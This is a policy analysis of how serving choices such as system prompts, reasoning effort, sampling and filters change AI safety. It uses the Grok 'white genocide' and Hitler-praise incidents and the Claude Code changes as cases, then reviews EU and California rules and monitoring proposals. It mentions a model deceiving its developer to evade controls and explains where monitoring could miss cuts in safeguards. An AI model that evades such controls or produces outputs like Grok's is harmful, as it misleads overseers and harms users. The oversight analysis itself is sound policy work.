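Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation and bypassed xAI's review process, according to a company statement that Neowin reproduced. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed and xAI fixed the problem within hours.

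xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks on changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

The July failure followed two changes. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to its public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*). Late on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds the chatbot, which unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The next day, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

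xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part as well. Both could be right, since the same instructions might have done less harm to a model with stronger safety training.

The New York Times tested the effect of system prompts more directly. According to The Decoder, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, using system prompts from different dates. Grok declined to say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but answered when given the July prompt. If the underlying model was the same each time, the prompt alone caused the difference.

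### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes. None of them affected the model weights, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium, so in practice the company's default determined how much reasoning they got. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default.

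The second change was meant to save computation by deleting old reasoning once when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

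For the third change, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no problem. In a broader set of tests run after the complaints, scores on one test fell by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

Anthropic's account covers intelligence and coding quality but has no figures for refusals or resistance to planted instructions, so it isn't evidence that the changes made Claude less safe. But the effect of effort on safety was worth testing, since in Fu and colleagues' long-document test, gpt-oss-120b fulfilled more harmful requests at medium effort than at high effort.

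User complaints helped reveal the problem in most of these cases. They may be much less useful when a model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests, because users who get the help they wanted have no reason to complain.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does take inference compute into account. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer should give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation.

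One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its setting allows it to do), which the Code says could come from "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". This is the main evidence against the claim that European rules ignore inference, which is largely true of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but not of the duties that apply above it.

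A recital also says that developers should consider the computing resources available at inference, partly because these can affect how well safeguards work. Developers have to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Inference compute is one suggested way to define these points, but each developer chooses its own and could use dates or training compute instead.

When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new risk assessment and report, it has to finish both before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a reasonable time to do so after learning of the problem. Developers of the most capable models also have to update their reports at least every six months, with some exceptions. All six changes in the table could have started and ended between two of these scheduled updates, since the longest lasted 34 days.

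The Code came out on 10 July 2025, after the GPT-4o and Grok failures, but those cases help show how its rules would work. Further post-training is on the list of examples, so an update like GPT-4o's could require a new assessment before release. But OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, and its test results looked good. A developer in that position might honestly conclude that no new report was needed.

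Lowering Claude Code's default effort would probably not have required an update either, because it made the model slightly less capable. Restoring the high default increased inference compute, but such an increase would add little to the reported risk if the developer had already assessed the model at its highest effort.

Model Reports also have to include the system prompt. Chan argues that this requirement covers the prompts for all the developer's own products, and that the reported prompts must match those in use. The AI Office could compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, or ask how the developer prevents unauthorised changes. Chan doubts that the requirement covers prompts written by other businesses, because the developer can't foresee them.

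Even on Chan's reading, the AI Office might not learn of a brief change before it is reversed. A developer has five business days to share an updated report after approving it internally, and Anthropic removed its word limits after four days.

Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem. The Code gives them access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Most customers may use a version in between, such as a medium-effort default with a particular filter. The developer must monitor the model within its own products, so it is still the party most likely to detect a change there.

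### "Substantially modified" in California

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. The California Legislature didn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish how they decide which ones qualify.

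The law is unclear on whether a change of configuration can count as a modification. It defines an AI model as a "system" that generates outputs from its inputs, which could include the software around the weights. But its rule for counting training compute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other material modifications", which suggests that modifying a model means training it. The second reading seems more natural, and under it an update like GPT-4o's could count, but a new system prompt or a lower default effort would not.

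A transparency report might not reveal the change. It covers things such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. The law doesn't specifically require them to disclose the default effort setting, the system prompt or the number of samples.

A large developer's duty to follow its own framework may matter more. If the developer promises in its framework that a classifier will check every conversation about biology, turning the classifier off would break that promise and could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. If it promises only "appropriate safeguards", it has much more freedom to cut them. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

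### What incident reports would catch

Under SB 53, developers have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
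- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

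None of the six changes appears to meet these definitions, even leaving aside when the law took effect and which models it covers. Grok's May failure involved an unauthorised modification, but the first category covers only the weights. This gap is significant because, as Chan points out, an unauthorised change could remove an instruction to refuse requests about chemical or biological weapons. The model could then become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

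The EU Code covers more kinds of harm. If a model is involved in causing serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the developer has to report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is 10 days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Indirect involvement counts, so a developer might have to report a sycophantic update if it contributed to serious harm to a user's mental health.

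These reports must also analyse the cause, including any failure of the safeguards. An investigator could therefore discover that the developer had turned off a scorer a month earlier. But someone would first have to suffer serious harm, and the developer would have to connect it to the model.

Many smaller failures might never be reported. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer, turning off best-of-4 sampling raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 10.9%. For a service with a billion queries a day, that is about 99 million more bad answers. Each might look like an ordinary mistake, and a report of one wouldn't show that the overall rate had risen.

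### When a company cuts safety compute

| Change | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| More inference compute makes the model materially more capable | A listed example of a reason to update the Model Report | New transparency report only if the change counts as a substantial modification |
| Fewer samples or weaker filters make behaviour worse, with capability unchanged | Update only if this materially undermines the report's explanation of why the risks are acceptable | Breach if it breaks a promise in a large developer's framework |

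Neither set of rules lists a reduction in safety compute as a trigger. But the Code's examples aren't exhaustive, and a material change in a model's propensities can be a trigger whatever its cause. The Code's definition of a model also includes versions with different safeguards. If safeguards become materially less effective and this changes the systemic risk, the developer may also have to review its whole safety framework.

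Suppose two companies plan to stop using best-of-16 to save money when demand is high. The first had shown that its model's risks were acceptable without any selection, so its explanation would still hold and it would have no reason to update its report. The second had relied on test results with best-of-16. If those results were essential to its case, it should complete a new assessment before making the change. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on the original report making clear which safeguards the company relied on. The Code helps by requiring developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their explanation would no longer hold, which could include removing the scorer.

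The duty is also limited to systemic risks. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, including those to public mental health, but a cut in inference compute that made a model somewhat more flattering or careless would probably not require a new report.

A cut in safety compute is therefore less likely to trigger a duty than a rise in capability, even when the cut makes the product more dangerous. This is partly because removing a scorer can leave every capability score unchanged, and the Code requires developers to define most of their risk levels by capabilities but makes measures of behaviour optional.

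A person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model usually has no duty under either set of rules. The Code makes the developer responsible and requires its safeguards to suit the way it releases the model. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't justify the release with a filter that runs only on its own servers.

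## Proposals for covering how models are served

A rule about how companies serve a model is useful only if someone can find out what the companies are doing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms a regulator could use for such a rule. Six monitor a service by recording what it does, seven verify such records, and seven enforce limits on the service.

### Which tools already exist

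Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale, using documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon had published by May 2026.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A major provider already uses the basic component | 15 | Token counts for each request, rate limits, output filters |
| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Hardware that confirms which software is running |
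| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model wrote an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy records for each request |

The top rating means only that a component exists, even if a regulator could not rely on it. For example, providers count tokens to bill their customers, and these counts could show a cut in reasoning effort because they separate reasoning tokens from the rest of the answer. But as Ansari describes them, none of the fifteen components records how many drafts a service discards or which scorer chooses among them.

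Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. They agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, and adopting those ratings would reduce the fifteen to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. With only seven items, neither figure is precise. The ratings can also go out of date quickly. One of the fifteen, the reporting of test results, rested partly on a product that OpenAI planned to shut down on 30 November.

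Ansari then considered how well each mechanism would work against people who don't cooperate. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. Against a deployer (whoever serves the model) with a state's resources, none was adequate and seventeen were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms depend on the deployer to operate them honestly. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival governments, but it matters less for a law covering ordinary companies, which can face fines for false reports.

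### Whether current rules ignore inference

Ansari says that the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice don't address inference. This is largely right about the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold but not about the duties that apply above it, since the EU's voluntary Code of Practice mentions increases in inference compute.

The other two examples are weak because neither the executive order nor the UK code has legal force today. Ansari's comparison leaves out California's SB 53, which would have supported the claim better because it has no explicit trigger for a change in inference compute.

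### Testing at several inference budgets

One proposal is for developers or outside testers to report results over a range of inference budgets instead of a single score, to catch both abilities that appear at high budgets and failures that appear at low ones.

Testers can cover part of the range without extra runs. If they record how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens also shows what the model would have solved with 10 million, provided the limit doesn't affect how the model works. Testers who draw 16 answers per prompt, then score and grade all of them, can also calculate the results of best-of-n sampling for every n up to 16.

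Other settings need separate runs, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five effort levels, four scaffolds and two system prompts make 40 configurations. Running AISI's main set of hacking tasks at a high token limit costs an estimated $3,600 or so per configuration, so testing all 40 would cost about $144,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a small company might not, and hacking is only one of the risks to test.

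A less demanding rule could require testing three configurations: the largest practical inference budget without safeguards, the default, and the cheapest setting a customer can choose. It would miss some unexpected effects, such as the large one Gringras found for one of three scaffolds.

### Publishing the tested configuration

A developer could also publish the configuration behind each safety result and give notice when the product no longer matches it. A developer reporting a 1% failure rate, for example, would have to say that it used best-of-4 sampling with a particular scorer, system prompt and effort level. If it later stopped using best-of-4 sampling, it would have to tell customers that the 1% figure no longer applied.

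Such a duty would have covered two of the changes to Claude Code, the lower default effort and the word limits, because Anthropic made them deliberately. It would not have covered the bug that deleted earlier reasoning or the code that brought back Grok's old instructions, because neither company intended those changes. A public record of what a company intends to run can therefore differ from what it is running.

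Attestation could close part of this gap. The provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, which produces a cryptographic statement of the software it has loaded. If the selection software also runs there, an outsider could confirm which scorer it uses and the number of drafts. Google and Amazon sell protected computing of this general kind, and Nvidia has chips that support it. But Ansari found that none of the four providers offered it through the interface developers use to call a model. Attestation wouldn't show whether the confirmed configuration was safe.

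Companies will object that scorers and filter settings are trade secrets, and that publishing them could help attackers. They could instead file the details with a regulator and publish a version number and the test results. The EU Code already works partly like this, since developers give the system prompt to the AI Office in their Model Reports.

A notice requirement could also produce too many notices, because companies run experiments constantly and some models adjust their reasoning to each request. It would be more practical to require notice only when a product leaves the range the developer tested. A company that had tested low, medium and high effort could then switch between them freely, but would have to give notice before offering a setting below low.

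### Testing the live service

Outside testers can look for changes without seeing the configuration. They could send test prompts to the live product every day and compare the failure rate with the one the developer reported.

In the earlier example with a perfect scorer, 1% of answers are bad with best-of-16 and 10.9% are bad without selection. Suppose testers send 300 prompts a day and investigate if more than 10 answers are bad. They would expect about three bad answers with selection and 33 without it. The test would almost certainly detect the loss of selection on the first day and raise a false alarm on fewer than one day in 3,000.

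A cut that lasts only part of the day is harder to detect. If the company turns selection off during the busiest hours, which carry 15% of its traffic, the overall failure rate is about 2.5%. Testers who spread their prompts across the day in proportion to traffic would see seven or eight bad answers in a day, which is below their alarm level. Over a week, they would see a clear difference, with about 52 bad answers instead of the 21 expected without the cut. If they tested only at night, they would see no change.

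Testing would still miss rare failures. At 300 prompts a day, a year of testing has only about a 10% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million requests.

This kind of testing costs little and doesn't involve users' conversations. Monitoring real conversations would catch problems that testers hadn't thought of, but someone has to store and examine private text. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers customers the option of having no logs kept. A law requiring longer storage would take that option away from businesses with confidential data.

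### California's report and the bills that followed

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended outside checks on models after release, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Governor Newsom had asked for the report in a September executive order, and a group of four experts advised the agency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

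- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies should undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

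This would be a considerable change from SB 53. As Singer and colleagues describe it, that law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and has the government verify their claims. Under the new recommendations, the state would decide what counts as safe enough.

Testing during deployment is the part that could cover inference settings, depending on details such as how often testers returned and whether they used the same settings as customers. Read literally, standards for all AI companies would also cover models below the training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

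One objection is that independent testing at every stage could be a heavy expense for a small company. There may also be too few qualified testers. California has begun to address the second problem with two recently signed laws, one that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and one that creates a register of AI auditors.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, including AB 1, which would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). With enough access, such an evaluator could see directly that a company had reduced its number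 of drafts, while outside testers have to infer it from the answers.

AB 1 would apply its strongest duties to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. This threshold protects small companies better than a uniform rule would. But research spending, like training compute, measures how much a company invests in building models, so a company that only served someone else's open-weight model would probably fall outside the bill, however many customers it had.

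A federal bill for emergencies, introduced in July, would require leading companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Throttling a model reduces its available inference compute. Unless the order protected safeguards, the company could keep serving as many users by drafting fewer answers per request.

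### Reporting where the compute goes

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. In Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the example categories are AI research and development, safety research, and external inference, which means serving customers. Outside auditors would check two things:

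1. They would confirm that the computers they can see are doing the work the company reported.
2. They would look for computers that the company had left out.

The purpose is to slow the development of more capable AI. A government could limit AI research to 10% of a company's compute, for instance, but only if it could measure that share. Lifland argues that delaying large training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods and progress could jump when the runs resumed. The disclosures could also help auditors confirm that a company hadn't turned off required monitoring on computers the auditors couldn't see.

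The same reports could show how much compute a company spends on safeguards when it serves a model. They would need a separate line for this, because under Lifland's example categories an answer, its discarded drafts and the classifier that checks it would all count as external inference.

A bill by California state senator Josh Becker would require monthly public reports on how much compute leading developers use for safety and for advancing capabilities, with independent evaluators verifying the reports. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and that the cost of the evaluators is undecided.

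Monthly totals could easily hide a cut in selection at busy times. With best-of-16, discarded drafts take 93.8% of the compute used for writing answers. If the company turns off selection for the busiest 15% of its traffic, the monthly figure falls only to 92.7%. In the example with a billion queries a day, users would get about 15 million more bad answers a day. Reporting the lowest hourly figure alongside the average would reveal the cut.

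A larger problem is that compute is a poor measure of safety. A company that switched to a more efficient classifier, as Anthropic did, or distilled best-of-16 sampling into its model's weights would report a sharp fall in the compute it uses for safety, although its product might be just as safe.

According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), Becker's bill would in some circumstances let the state's emergency services office require developers to dedicate a percentage of their compute to risk mitigation. Such a minimum could do harm, because companies would have less reason to improve wasteful safeguards if those counted towards the quota. It would be better to treat a sudden fall in the percentage as a reason to test the service again.

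Companies may also object that the figures would reveal their research plans. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, so auditors could check the full records while the public saw either broad percentages or nothing.

### Thresholds that count inference

Legislators could count inference toward the compute threshold that brings a model under the law. The simplest version would count all the compute used to serve the model. At one answer per query, the earlier service uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day and would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ in 50 days. With best-of-16, it would reach it in just over three days. The company could postpone its legal duties by drafting fewer answers, even if the extra drafts were meant for safety. Someone who used the same model for a few dangerous tasks would never come close to the threshold.

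A threshold on the compute used for each task would target dangerous uses better. But Ord points out that whether the law applies would then depend on the user as well as the model. The developer might not know in advance which customers would bring it under the law, and might have to monitor all of them to find out.

The law could avoid this by using the largest inference budget the developer offers. Suppose the model trained with 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP is available with up to 100 times the usual inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, it would perform like a model trained with about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. Villalobos and Atkinson's range is 9 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. A model with public weights also has no largest budget.

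These estimates are too uncertain to use for deciding whether a company has legal duties. They would be more useful for deciding when to test again. A regulator could require new tests whenever a developer raised its largest inference budget tenfold, without having to convert inference compute into training compute.

### Duties on cloud providers

Some researchers would place duties on cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require these providers to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify customers to prevent money laundering. In later work, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers could also keep records, check customers' claims and help enforce the rules.

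The main attraction of overseeing inference through cloud providers is that they can see some activity that the developer can't. If a business downloads an open-weight model and serves it to millions of people on rented chips, the cloud provider knows who the business is and how much compute it uses. A regulator could then contact the business and test its service. But the usage records alone wouldn't show whether the business had removed a filter.

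These duties would be harder to apply to inference than to training. A large training run has one identifiable customer and may last for months, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Checking the content of each request would also intrude on users' privacy much more than recording the size of a training run. A reasonable compromise might be to verify the identity of large customers and record their total use without inspecting the text of their requests.

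That compromise would miss small dangerous uses. In the earlier example, answering 10,000 questions with 14 times the usual tokens took about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the efficiency assumed for the training run, that is about 21 chip-hours, and probably several times as many in practice. Either is too small to stand out from the usage of a cloud provider's ordinary customers. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, no cloud provider is involved.
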